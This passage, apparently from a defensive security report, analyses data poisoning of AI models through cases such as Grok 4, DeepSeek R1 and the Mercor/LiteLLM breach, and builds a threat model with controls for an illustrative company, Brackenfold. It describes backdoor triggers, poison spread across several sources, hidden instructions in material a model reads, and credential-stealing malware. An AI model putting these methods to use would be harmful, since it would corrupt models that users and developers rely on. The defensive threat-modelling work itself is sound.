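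The report about xAI's model Grok 4 concerns a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). In an essay that preceded the joint report, Banerjee writes that xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were so common that a prompt containing little more than his name switched off the model's safeguards. Banerjee describes this as an accident, because Pliny had published the jailbreaks for people to use. If Banerjee is right, ordinary public posts created a working backdoor in a commercial model. However, Grok can also search X while it answers, so it may have found the jailbreaks that way instead of learning them in training. Testing the model with its search tools switched off would help show which explanation is correct.

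Pliny says he deliberately carried out a poisoning attack that he calls "Basilisk Venom". Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 he backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training. They cite a text that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim rests on his own word. Banerjee was more cautious in an earlier essay, where he allowed that Pliny might have been secretly poisoning public repositories but knew of no evidence for it.

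Outsiders could check part of the claim, because DeepSeek has published R1's weights. They could run the model offline and compare its response to the planted text with its response to similar, unpublished jailbreaks. A much stronger response to the planted text would suggest that R1 had learned it. Without this comparison, they can't rule out that the text is just a good jailbreak that would work on a model that had never seen it. The training data would settle the matter more directly, but DeepSeek has not released it.

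The Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 Russian websites, has published millions of articles, apparently aimed at AI crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. He notes that NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so others cannot repeat its test. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites came almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers attribute this to chatbots with web search using poor sources when they find no good ones. A developer could fix that by changing how the chatbot searches, without retraining the model.

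Poison Fountain is an openly declared campaign to damage AI models, with its own Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain. The Register, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that its anonymous organisers were asking website operators to link to pages of subtly faulty code so that AI crawlers would collect it. The organisers described machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and were encouraged by the 250-document experiments. Those experiments are a poor guide to the campaign's chances because they planted backdoors, whereas faulty code with no trigger is meant to degrade a model generally, which would probably take far more than a few hundred pages. The faulty code could still be a nuisance to Brackenfold, whose filter would keep any of it that runs.

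### The Mercor breach

The incident that came closest to the post-training data of leading AI companies was a theft from Mercor, a company that recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026, intruders entered Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs send requests to many AI models.

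The intruders reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their automated release process. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, which exposed a credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the malicious versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They searched each machine they ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what they found to a server unconnected to the project.

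The malicious releases came out on 24 March. LiteLLM gives this date, and it is confirmed by a log kept that day by FutureSearch (2026), the firm that first reported the malware to PyPI. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) wrongly dates the releases to 27 March, probably because the same group attacked two packages in one week. Datadog Security Labs dates the LiteLLM attack to 24 March and the attack on telnyx, a telephony package, to 27 March.

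Estimates of how long the releases were available also vary. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the best figure, since PyPI runs the store that hosted the releases. It puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, nearly four times LiteLLM's estimate. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it.

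In that time, the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, so nearly half were fetching whatever version was newest. Users who had set their software to install an older version were safe. The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

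Mercor was one of the companies that installed a malicious version. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated 25 June, says that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor had publicly confirmed the incident at the start of April, by which time the extortion gang Lapsus$ was claiming to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that security researchers believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

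Mercor and the Lapsus$ gang give very different accounts of how much was stolen. Lapsus$ claimed up to four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. It also reports that the names and social security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have been exposed. In its public summary of the investigation, Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It also says that the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers use their own platforms for the work. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos, so it probably had some genuine material, but the samples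 don't show how much it took in total.

AI companies were particularly worried about their training methods. The Next Web, citing Wired, said the breach may have revealed how Mercor's customers select data, instruct labellers and train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. The breach does not seem to have hurt Mercor much commercially. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was discussing an investment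 at twice its previous valuation.

All the public evidence is of data theft, and nobody has shown that the intruders changed any training examples. Tampering is still a concern because a stolen key that can read a dataset can often write to it too. The intruders had up to a week inside Mercor, which produces post-training data, and altering a small number of those records might be enough to plant a backdoor. Mercor's published findings cover what was taken but not whether anything was altered. The company says it shared specific findings with each customer, so it may have checked for alterations and reported the results privately. Customers who kept the work on their own platforms were less exposed to both theft and alteration.

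Theft can also make later poisoning easier, because someone who knows a company's selection rules and labelling instructions can write poisoned examples that look like normal work. If Brackenfold's contractor suffered a similar breach, the company would need to ask which of its 40,000 tasks (an illustrative figure) the intruder had copied and whether the intruder could have edited any of them.

### Whether criminals have a reason to poison data

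Banerjee and Aarne argue that criminals gain little from poisoning because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They consider a scheme in which a criminal buys certain shares, biases the models that investors consult in favour of those shares, and sells once the price rises. They think this would be a poor way to make money because of the unpredictable effect on trading, the difficulty of timing and the attention of regulators.

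LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 supports their view. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that the project accidentally published in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers removed the exposed file but did not revoke the key. In October, an unidentified attacker used it to reach the project's code and then released another version that stole credentials. The release had about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. This fits a known fraud in which criminals run AI services on accounts that their victims pay for. A poisoned dataset, by contrast, might take months to reach a released model, if it ever did.

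The argument about skill is weaker, because buying expired web domains or writing 100 misleading examples is not difficult, although making the result reliable is hard. Criminals may also gain more from poisoning as coding agents spread, because an agent with a backdoor could send out the same kinds of passwords and keys that the LiteLLM malware collected. Some people with a financial motive are not cybercriminals. Companies already pay to appear higher in search results, and a seller of software packages could profit from an assistant that recommended its products. Planting such a preference would not require a break-in, but it may not work well yet, since most of a planted brand preference disappeared after clean fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

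Criminals with no interest in poisoning training data can also sell their access to someone who wants to poison it. TeamPCP has reportedly said that it wants to work with extortion groups, and a similar group could work with an intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right that criminals rarely have a good reason to poison a frontier model themselves. Brackenfold should still include criminals in its threat model, because they are among the people most likely to obtain working credentials for its data store. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but the risk of arrest did not prevent the attacks.

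### Why confirmed cases are so few

The shortage of confirmed cases could mean that attackers rarely succeed, that developers rarely notice, or that those who notice keep quiet. The number of cases the public hears about depends on all three:

expected public cases = successful attacks × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose attackers had poisoned 20 models, developers had a 10% chance of detecting each case, and each detected case had a 25% chance of becoming public. The expected number of public cases would be 0.5, and the chance of having none would be about e^(−0.5), or 61%. With 120 poisoned models, that chance would fall to about 5%. These figures are illustrative and treat the cases as independent. Under these assumptions, a lack of public cases could rule out a very large number of attacks but not a few dozen.

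Successful attacks are probably rare, because poisoning is slow, its outcome is uncertain, and most attackers have quicker ways to get what they want. For example, a government that wants secrets can steal them, and one that wants to damage a system can often attack it directly.

Detection is also likely to be poor. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor, and automated screening of training data has done badly in experiments. Banerjee suspects that some developers move too fast to run even the simple checks that would reveal tampering with a model's weights. Investigators who find strange behaviour may still be unable to prove that anyone intended it, as in the Grok 4 case.

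Some of the reason to think poisoning goes unreported comes from other kinds of sabotage. Banerjee argues that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, since victims don't want to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one. ByteDance confirmed its intern's sabotage only after rumours had spread online, two months after dismissing him. Mercor was under pressure to speak because a gang was boasting about the stolen data and the breach involved personal information. A company that privately discovered 100 poisoned training records might face neither pressure.

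How much the lack of confirmed cases means also depends on the type of poisoning. Thousands of researchers and hobbyists test every major public model for jailbreaks and political bias, and developers cannot stop them from publishing what they find. If crude poisoning had badly affected one of these models, someone outside the company would probably have noticed, although proving the cause would be harder. Outsiders have almost no chance of accidentally finding a backdoor that responds only to an obscure phrase in one customer's code, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded in planting one.

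## Building a threat model of a training pipeline

With so few confirmed attacks to learn from, a security team has to study the pipeline itself to work out where poison could enter. The team lists what it needs to protect, maps how data moves between those things, and marks the points where data crosses between parts of the pipeline that are trusted to different degrees. It then lists the threats at each point, ranks them, and assigns each one an owner and a control (a measure that makes the attack less likely or less harmful).

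Building the threat model takes people from several departments. At Brackenfold, only the engineer who maintains the crawler knows which sites it visits, and only the manager who deals with the labelling contractor knows how the contractor hires. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, an early guide for Microsoft, partly because security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills. Much of the guide consists of questions that both groups could discuss.

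### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

For this purpose, an asset is anything an attacker could change in order to change the model.

| Asset | What an attacker could achieve by changing it |
|---|---|
| Raw data, such as crawled files | Train the model on code of the attacker's choosing |
| Labels, including worked answers and ratings | Pair an ordinary task with an unsafe solution |
| Filters | Let chosen files through, or discard safe examples that compete with them |
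| Training code and settings | Give one source more weight than the company intended |
| Checkpoints | Replace the weights without touching any data |
| Evaluation sets | Make a bad model pass its tests |

Evaluation sets are easy to overlook in a threat model because the model does not learn from them directly. Developers often stop training when the error on a separate validation set starts to rise. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, note that changing a single item in that set may cause a false rise and end training early. The threat model should also include the records of where data came from, because Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter them to disguise poisoned data.

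The next step is to draw a diagram with boxes for programs and data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them. Brackenfold's diagram would show crawled files passing through the filters into the training set, where they join the contractor's tasks, the ratings and the earlier model's solutions. From there, arrows lead through training to the checkpoint store, the release tests and the customers. Two more arrows lead back to the training set, one for customers' ratings and one for the solutions each model writes for its successor. OWASP lists the places to look for poisoning on such a diagram. An attacker may change data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, or submit poisoned data through the live product. An employee may be able to do several of these.

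The diagram should also show the order of the steps. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights less precisely, and Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can look harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed. If Brackenfold tested the full model and then compressed it, it would have tested a different file from the one customers use.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted party or system to a more trusted one. Brackenfold has two obvious ones, where the crawler downloads strangers' files and where customers submit ratings. Microsoft noted in an early paper on securing AI that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset if they are free to contribute to it.

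Other boundaries are easier to miss. Brackenfold's staff may treat the contractor's deliveries as internal data because the two companies have a contract. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider, which would put a boundary at the contractor's upload page. There is also a boundary wherever the earlier model reads outside text while writing solutions, even though the model runs on Brackenfold's own machines.

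### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE, originally from Microsoft, is a widely used method for listing threats. The name is an acronym for six types of threat, each of which violates a different security property.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at Brackenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An intruder submits tasks under a labeller's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder edits solutions in the data store |
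| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An engineer denies changing a filter, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains the filter rules and writes code to pass them |
| Denial of service | Availability | Junk files make a crawl unusable |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A labeller's account gains the right to edit other people's tasks |

The team takes each asset in turn and asks how each of the six threats could happen to it. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security blog post, applies the method to a small program that recognises huskies in photographs. The author remarks that people often forget repudiation, and the post's own list has no safeguard against someone who changes the model file and denies it. That gap would badly hamper a poisoning investigation, which depends on knowing who changed what.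 A thorough analysis can also produce an unwieldy list. Microsoft's software for drawing these diagrams generated 96 threats for this small system, many of them repetitive.

The six categories also fit machine learning awkwardly. The husky post classifies deliberately misleading input images as spoofing in one place and as tampering in another. A more serious problem for poisoning is that "tampering" covers every aim an attacker might have. Files that make Brackenfold's assistant slightly worse would share an entry with files that plant a backdoor, although the backdoor is more dangerous and much harder to notice, so the team has to add the intended effect to each entry.

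STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's adaptation of STRIDE, starts from the ways each machine-learning asset can fail. A labelled dataset, for example, fails if enough items go missing, enough false items enter or enough labels change. Mauri and Damiani link each failure to a security property and that property to a STRIDE threat, so a team has to guess less about what tampering means for a set of labels.

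Their scheme still leaves gaps for a company like Brackenfold. It defines integrity in terms of changes by unauthorised third parties, which leaves out a labeller with a valid login and a stranger who publishes bad code in their own repository. Their general table also omits tampering as a threat to raw data, although their case study's table includes it. A team that copied the general table would have no tampering entry for its crawled code.

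### Working backwards with attack trees

While STRIDE starts from the components, an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Some branches are alternatives, and others are conditions that the attacker must meet together. Here is a simplified tree for a backdoor in Brackenfold's assistant.

- **Goal:** the released assistant writes flawed login code when a trigger appears. The attacker needs all of the following:
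  - Enough poisoned examples enter the training set by at least one route:
    - the crawler copies the attacker's code and the filters keep it
    - someone submits poisoned tasks through the contractor
    - the earlier model follows hidden instructions while writing solutions
  - The behaviour survives later training and the release tests
  - The trigger reaches a file that the assistant reads for a customer

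Suppose the three routes have a 10%, 10% and 8% chance of succeeding in a given year, and that they are independent. (These and all other figures for Brackenfold are illustrative.) The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.92) ≈ 25%

If the behaviour then has a 50% chance of surviving and the attacker has a 50% chance of placing the trigger, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Closing the contractor route completely would lower this to about 4%. Better release tests that halved the chance of survival would lower it to about 3%, because every route depends on the behaviour surviving. A list of threats by component would not show that better tests reduce the risk more than closing the contractor route.

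Mauri and Damiani use trees to show which attacks a control leaves possible. Their case study is a European renewable-energy company that trains a model on readings from its power stations to predict equipment failures. A device at each station signs the readings, and the company's platform adds the labels later. The tree for tampering has one branch for injecting false readings and another for changing the labels on real ones. They remove the first branch because the readings are signed, but keep the second because the signatures do not protect the labels. Removing the first branch is safe only while the signing keys stay secret, and Mauri and Damiani later describe injection as harder than changing labels rather than impossible.

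An attack tree covers only the goal at its top. If nobody on the team thinks of an attacker who wants the assistant to recommend a particular software package, no tree will cover that goal.

### The MITRE ATLAS catalogue

Teams can check their lists against ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The main entry on data poisoning is *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020), which covers attackers who change data or labels to embed a weakness that may be hard to detect and that a trigger activates later.

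Other MITRE entries match particular parts of Brackenfold's pipeline. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers attackers who release poisoned data publicly, which is close to what a stranger with a repository would do. The contractor falls under *Data*, an entry on supply-chain compromise that explicitly covers altering labels from an outside labelling service. Direct changes to weights in the checkpoint store belong under *Poison AI Model*. *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers attempts to make a dataset less useful and waste its owner's time on corrections, which a team focused on backdoors might overlook.

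ATLAS gives different organisations a common name for the same attack. OWASP's page on data poisoning cites the ATLAS number alongside the matching entries in other lists. But ATLAS doesn't show which techniques matter most to Brackenfold, and its poisoning entry fits user ratings poorly. The entry describes poison arriving through a compromised supply chain or after an attacker has gained access to the system, whereas a customer needs only an ordinary account to submit dishonest ratings. Batzolis and colleagues add that ATLAS is organised by the steps of an attack, which suits people hunting for intruders better than people dividing up responsibility for a pipeline. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet link any of these entries to the files and systems they affect, so a team can't find countermeasures that way.

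### Microsoft's 2019 guidance and what came later

Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because developers relied on unvetted public data and there were no standard ways to detect or counter an attack. They advised developers to assume that their training data had been compromised, and OWASP was still giving the same advice in 2024. This assumption raises the question of how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data.

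Several of their other questions would be uncomfortable for Brackenfold. One is whether a data provider has a way to tell its customers about a break-in. The company's contract with the labelling firm may not require this. Another is whether the company could trace a bad example to the moment it entered the dataset. It could probably do so for a crawled file, which has an address and a date, but perhaps not for a rating. They also suggest asking how you would poison your own data sources to harm a competitor, which is a good way to start a discussion among engineers who are not used to thinking like attackers.

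The 2019 guide also rates each threat on Microsoft's severity scale. It rates targeted poisoning, which makes a system fail on chosen examples, as "critical" and compares it to an intruder gaining lasting access to a network. It rates indiscriminate poisoning, which spoils the dataset as a whole, as "important" and compares it to an attack that takes a valuable service offline. The lower rating for indiscriminate poisoning fits the evidence that general damage is easier to notice, but applying these ratings requires knowing what the attacker wants, and a team that has just found suspicious files may not know that.

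Microsoft announced a revised severity scheme in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), and by November 2024 the company was rating poisoning by who uses the affected model. Poisoning is critical if the model makes decisions about other users or produces content for them, and low if only the attacker sees the results. A responder can usually establish quickly which case applies. However, Brackenfold serves one model to all its customers, so nearly every poisoning threat would be critical, and the scale would not help the company decide which to tackle first. Microsoft (2026) has since begun extending its secure software development process to cover more AI-specific concerns.

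OWASP's *AI Security Overview* adds much of the procedure for turning a list of threats into decisions. It begins with questions that rule threats in or out. One is who trains the model. If a supplier does, the threat is a model that arrives already poisoned, and if the company does, the threats are poisoned data and direct tampering. Brackenfold has to plan for both cases because it fine-tunes a downloaded model. OWASP also notes that a company doesn't need to defend against attempts to reconstruct its training data if that data isn't sensitive, which would apply to Brackenfold's crawled public code.

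For the threats that remain, OWASP lists factors for judging likelihood, including the attacker's access, motive, skill and risk of getting caught, the number of potential attackers, and the record of past incidents. These factors can conflict; for example, strangers with repositories are numerous but have little control over what reaches the model.

The company can then reduce a risk, transfer it to someone else, avoid it by changing its plans, or accept it. OWASP recommends keeping the decisions in a risk register, a list that gives each risk an owner, a severity, a treatment and a status. If a supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, the company has to accept the risk, add its own protections or stop using the supplier.

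### Brackenfold's threat table

Brackenfold's team scores each threat with a simple formula:

score = chance of entry × (1 − chance of notice) × cost

The chance of entry is the team's estimate of how likely an attacker is, within a year, to poison or alter the component enough to affect the model. The chance of notice is the chance that the company spots the attack before release. Damage is rated from 1 to 10, where 10 means the attacker fully controls the released model. An employee currently checks each monthly batch of ratings before it enters training.

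| Component | Attacker and route | Consequence | Chance of notice | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's examples | A labeller, or an intruder with a labeller's login, submits tasks with planted flaws | Backdoor or targeted error | 20% | 1 |
| Public code | A stranger publishes repositories that the crawler copies | Targeted error or backdoor, though the attacker can't control how much gets in | 10% | 2 |
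| Earlier model's text | A stranger hides instructions in material that the model reads while writing solutions | The new model learns to follow such instructions | 20% | 3 |
| Filters | An employee or intruder changes a rule so that chosen files pass | Easier entry for poisoned code | 20% | 4 |
| User ratings | A group of accounts approves insecure suggestions | Lasting bias towards insecure code | 75% | 5 |
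| Checkpoint store | An intruder with a stolen key replaces the weights | Control of the whole model | 50% | 6 |

The contractor's examples come first because a fairly small number of them might be enough to poison the model, and because the model learns to imitate them directly. The company runs each solution to check that it works, but working code can still contain a security flaw. Public code comes second because its attackers can't see the pipeline. The checkpoint store comes last, although a compromise there would do the most damage, because an intruder would first need a key to it.

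| Component | Score | First control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's examples | 0.10 × 0.80 × 8 = 0.64 | Review a sample of tasks | Manager of the contractor |
| Public code | 0.10 × 0.90 × 6 = 0.54 | Limit the code accepted from new accounts | Crawler engineer |
| Earlier model's text | 0.08 × 0.80 × 6 = 0.38 | Keep outside text away from the model while it writes | Head of training |
| Filters | 0.04 × 0.80 × 8 = 0.26 | Require a second engineer to approve changes | Head of data engineering |
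| User ratings | 0.20 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.20 | Keep the monthly check | Product manager |
| Checkpoint store | 0.02 × 0.50 × 10 = 0.10 | Compare fingerprints before each use | Security engineer |

The company can introduce some controls ahead of higher-ranked ones. OWASP advises starting with the highest risks but also giving priority to cheap measures that work quickly. Comparing checkpoint fingerprints takes little effort, so the security engineer might do it in the first week.

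Each new control changes the ranking. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the contractor's tasks, as in the earlier example with 50 poisoned tasks among 40,000, but recognise only half of the planted flaws they see. Their chance of catching at least one is then about 72%, compared with 92% if they recognised every flaw they saw. Combined with the existing 20% chance of detection, this cuts the contractor's score from 0.64 to about 0.18 and moves it from first place to fifth, leaving public code at the top. The remaining 0.18 is the residual risk, which someone with the authority to accept it should accept explicitly.

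### If ratings feed training automatically

Now suppose Brackenfold starts updating its assistant every night and lets ratings enter training without the monthly check. The diagram hardly changes, but the check was the main control at that trust boundary. If the chance of noticing an attack falls from 75% to 15%, the score for user ratings rises from 0.20 to 0.68, which ranks them first whether or not the company has started reviewing the contractor's work.

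The true increase is probably larger, because the attacker also gets faster feedback. A group that submits dishonest ratings on Monday can test the assistant on Tuesday and adjust. If faster feedback doubled the chance of entry to 40%, the score would reach 1.36, more than twice that of any other component. The consequences could also be worse if the company kept rated conversations as training data, since prompt injections could then enter that data every night.

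Marshall and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2019, when they told reviewers to ask whether a system used reinforcement learning on uncurated public content. The husky post shows how a team can prepare for such a change. It lists poisoning through mislabelled user uploads but marks it as not applicable, because the program does not learn from uploads. Keeping the entry is useful if the team records the assumption behind it and reopens the entry when a product manager proposes to change the design.

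### Poison spread across several sources

A team working from a table with one row per component may check each source separately and miss an attack that uses several. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, 40 poisoned records had no effect but 100 nearly always worked. If Brackenfold's model had a similar threshold, an attacker could place 50 poisoned examples among the contractor's tasks and 50 among the earlier model's solutions. The company uses both sources in the same fine-tuning stage, so its model would train on all 100, while a test model trained on either source alone might behave normally.

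There is little direct evidence for this kind of attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows a similar blind spot in deployed applications, where a script and a settings file that look harmless separately can together alter a model's output. The work did not involve changing any training data, so the result supports the objection only by analogy.

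The objection is still sound, but Brackenfold can answer most of it by adding the combined training set to the table as a separate asset. The owner of that row would look for similar unusual examples across all the sources and test a model trained on the full mixture. The attack tree also helps because it groups the routes under one goal.

If an attacker needed separate access to the contractor and the earlier model, the yearly chances of 10% and 8% used above would give only a 0.8% chance of both, assuming the two were independent. But some routes share a cause. For example, the crawler might copy a public repository that the earlier model also reads while writing solutions, so one stranger could affect both the crawled data and the model's solutions without breaking into anything. The team should note which rows the same person could reach, and avoid multiplying their chances as if they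 were independent.

### Ranking with uncertain numbers

Nobody knows that the yearly chance of a dishonest labeller is 10%, so the scores are less precise than they look. Mauri and Damiani's case study has the same weakness. They used DREAD, which rates a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing averaged 4.0 and tampering 4.4. Their totals differed by only two points out of 50, so a colleague who rated spoofing two points higher on one item would have produced a tie. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and that DREAD is no longer recommended as the only method.

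One response is to use broad categories such as "critical" and "important", which avoid false precision. But for Brackenfold, Microsoft's later scheme would put almost everything in the top category, and the company would still have to choose where to spend its money.

It is more useful to check which conclusions would still hold if the guesses were wrong. If the true chance of entry for each component could be half or double the team's estimate, the contractor's score would lie between 0.32 and 1.28, and that of public code between 0.27 and 1.08, so the order of the top two is unreliable. The checkpoint store would stay below both, because its score could not exceed 0.20. Comparing two designs for the same component is more reliable still, because both scores use the same estimate for the chance of entry. Dropping the monthly check multiplies the score for ratings by 0.85 / 0.25, or 3.4,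 whatever the chance of entry.

The company can also replace some guesses with measurements. It could plant 20 harmless but recognisable flaws among the contractor's tasks, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before training. If they found six, their estimated detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. That range is wide, but the result would cast doubt on the assumption that reviewers recognise half of the flaws they see.

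## Controlling who can change data, filters and training runs

Most of the controls in Brackenfold's threat table depend on limiting who can change what. Suppose the company started with a single service account (a login for programs instead of people) that could copy files in, rewrite them, edit filters, start training and publish a model. Anyone who stole the account's key could poison the model at any stage. Brackenfold therefore has to split the account's permissions and decide who holds each one. Its arrangements here, like all its figures, are illustrative.

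### Six permissions to keep apart

| Permission | Who holds it | What an attacker with only this permission could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Training engineers, reviewers and the training program | Steal the data, or study it and write poison that looks normal |
| Add data | The crawler, the contractor and the ratings service, each in its own area | Insert poisoned examples, but not touch existing ones |
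| Alter or delete data | The cleaning program, until the dataset is finished | Turn honest examples into poisoned ones |
| Change a filter | Data engineers, with a second engineer's approval | Let chosen files through, or discard safe ones |
| Start a training run | The training team | Train on an unapproved dataset, or repeat one source many times |
| Promote a checkpoint to release | The head of training and the security engineer, acting together | Send customers a model that nobody has tested |

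Permission to alter data is more dangerous than permission to add it, because someone who edits an existing solution can introduce a flaw that is recorded under another person's name. Permission to start a training run can also be dangerous, because the person who holds it usually chooses the settings. If they repeat the contractor's tasks ten times, the model trains on ten poisoned tasks 100 times. That may work less well than 100 different examples, but the attacker has to poison only ten tasks.

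Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for training pipelines and for the registries that hold finished models. It also advises storing reward models apart from other models and data, and suggests that developers consider blocking all human access to weights. At Brackenfold, the crawler's account can only add files to the crawl area. If malware stole the account's key, as the malicious LiteLLM releases stole keys from other companies' machines, the attacker could add public code but could not edit the contractor's solutions.

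Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive job so that no one can complete it alone. The engineer who maintains Brackenfold's filters cannot approve the finished dataset or start a training run. That engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague to get a chosen file into the model.

Approval by a second person applies the same idea to a single change. The approval has to cover an exact version, because an engineer could otherwise show a colleague a harmless filter and replace it before it takes effect. Brackenfold's system therefore records the fingerprint of the approved version and runs nothing else. Approval helps only if the approver reads the change. If approvers notice half of the malicious changes that other checks miss, the chance of catching one rises from 20% to 60%, and the score for filters in the threat table falls from 0.26 to 0.13.

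Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each new model release and someone independent to confirm that the model in use matches the authorised checkpoint. They would also log who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, perhaps an hour, and the program using it then has to request another. The key that LiteLLM's developers accidentally published in May 2026 still worked in October, whereas an hour-long key would have expired the same day. Short lifetimes help much less against an intruder who remains on the machine, because they can request new keys as the program does.

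### Freezing the finished dataset

Before each training run, Brackenfold merges the filtered sources into one dataset, computes a fingerprint of every file, and copies everything to write-once storage, which accepts new files but prevents existing ones from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. The training program can only read from this storage. Before training starts, the program recomputes the fingerprints and stops if any has changed.

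*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and American and allied partners, recommends the same response. If the database fails its integrity check, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. The NSA also advises storing each lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed, instead of overwriting the original. It accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old material, so Brackenfold should choose its retention dates carefully. A ten-year lock would conflict with any legal requirement to erase a customer's conversation sooner.

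Text takes up little storage. If Brackenfold's 2 million files average 10 kilobytes, one frozen version is about 20 gigabytes and a year of monthly versions is about 240 gigabytes. Even 11 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, are about 44 terabytes.

Freezing a dataset also preserves any poison that entered earlier. An attacker could still point the training run at a different dataset, so the approval for a run should include the dataset's fingerprint as well as its location. Weights are harder to protect this way because they change constantly during training, which leaves no fixed fingerprint to check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

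A company also needs backups that an intruder in its main systems cannot reach. In its draft cybersecurity profile, NIST recommends protected and regularly tested backups of clean datasets, validated models and configuration files. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping copies of the data in several distant places. Separate control matters at least as much as distance, because if one administrator can write to every copy, a single stolen password puts them all at risk. A backup that updates automatically will also copy any tampering. Brackenfold keeps its second copy with another cloud provider, under an account that its data engineers cannot use, and restores it every three months to check that it works.

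### Keeping logs out of reach

An engineer who can change a filter and also edit the log can hide the change. Brackenfold's programs therefore send each log entry immediately to a separate store. The security engineer runs that store but has no permission to alter training data. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is the function that computes fingerprints. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so the log no longer matches a copy held elsewhere.

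The NSA recommends a signed ledger that accepts only additions, so that no single party can manipulate data undetected. Banerjee and Aarne would also record every filter and transformation that a developer applies to the data, which would help investigators find where poison entered. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring training pipelines continuously, with alerts for activity that passes a risk threshold. Brackenfold might set an alert for any filter change in the two days before it builds a dataset. Logs identify people only by their accounts, so an intruder who uses a labeller's password will appear as that labeller.

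### Protecting and testing the filters

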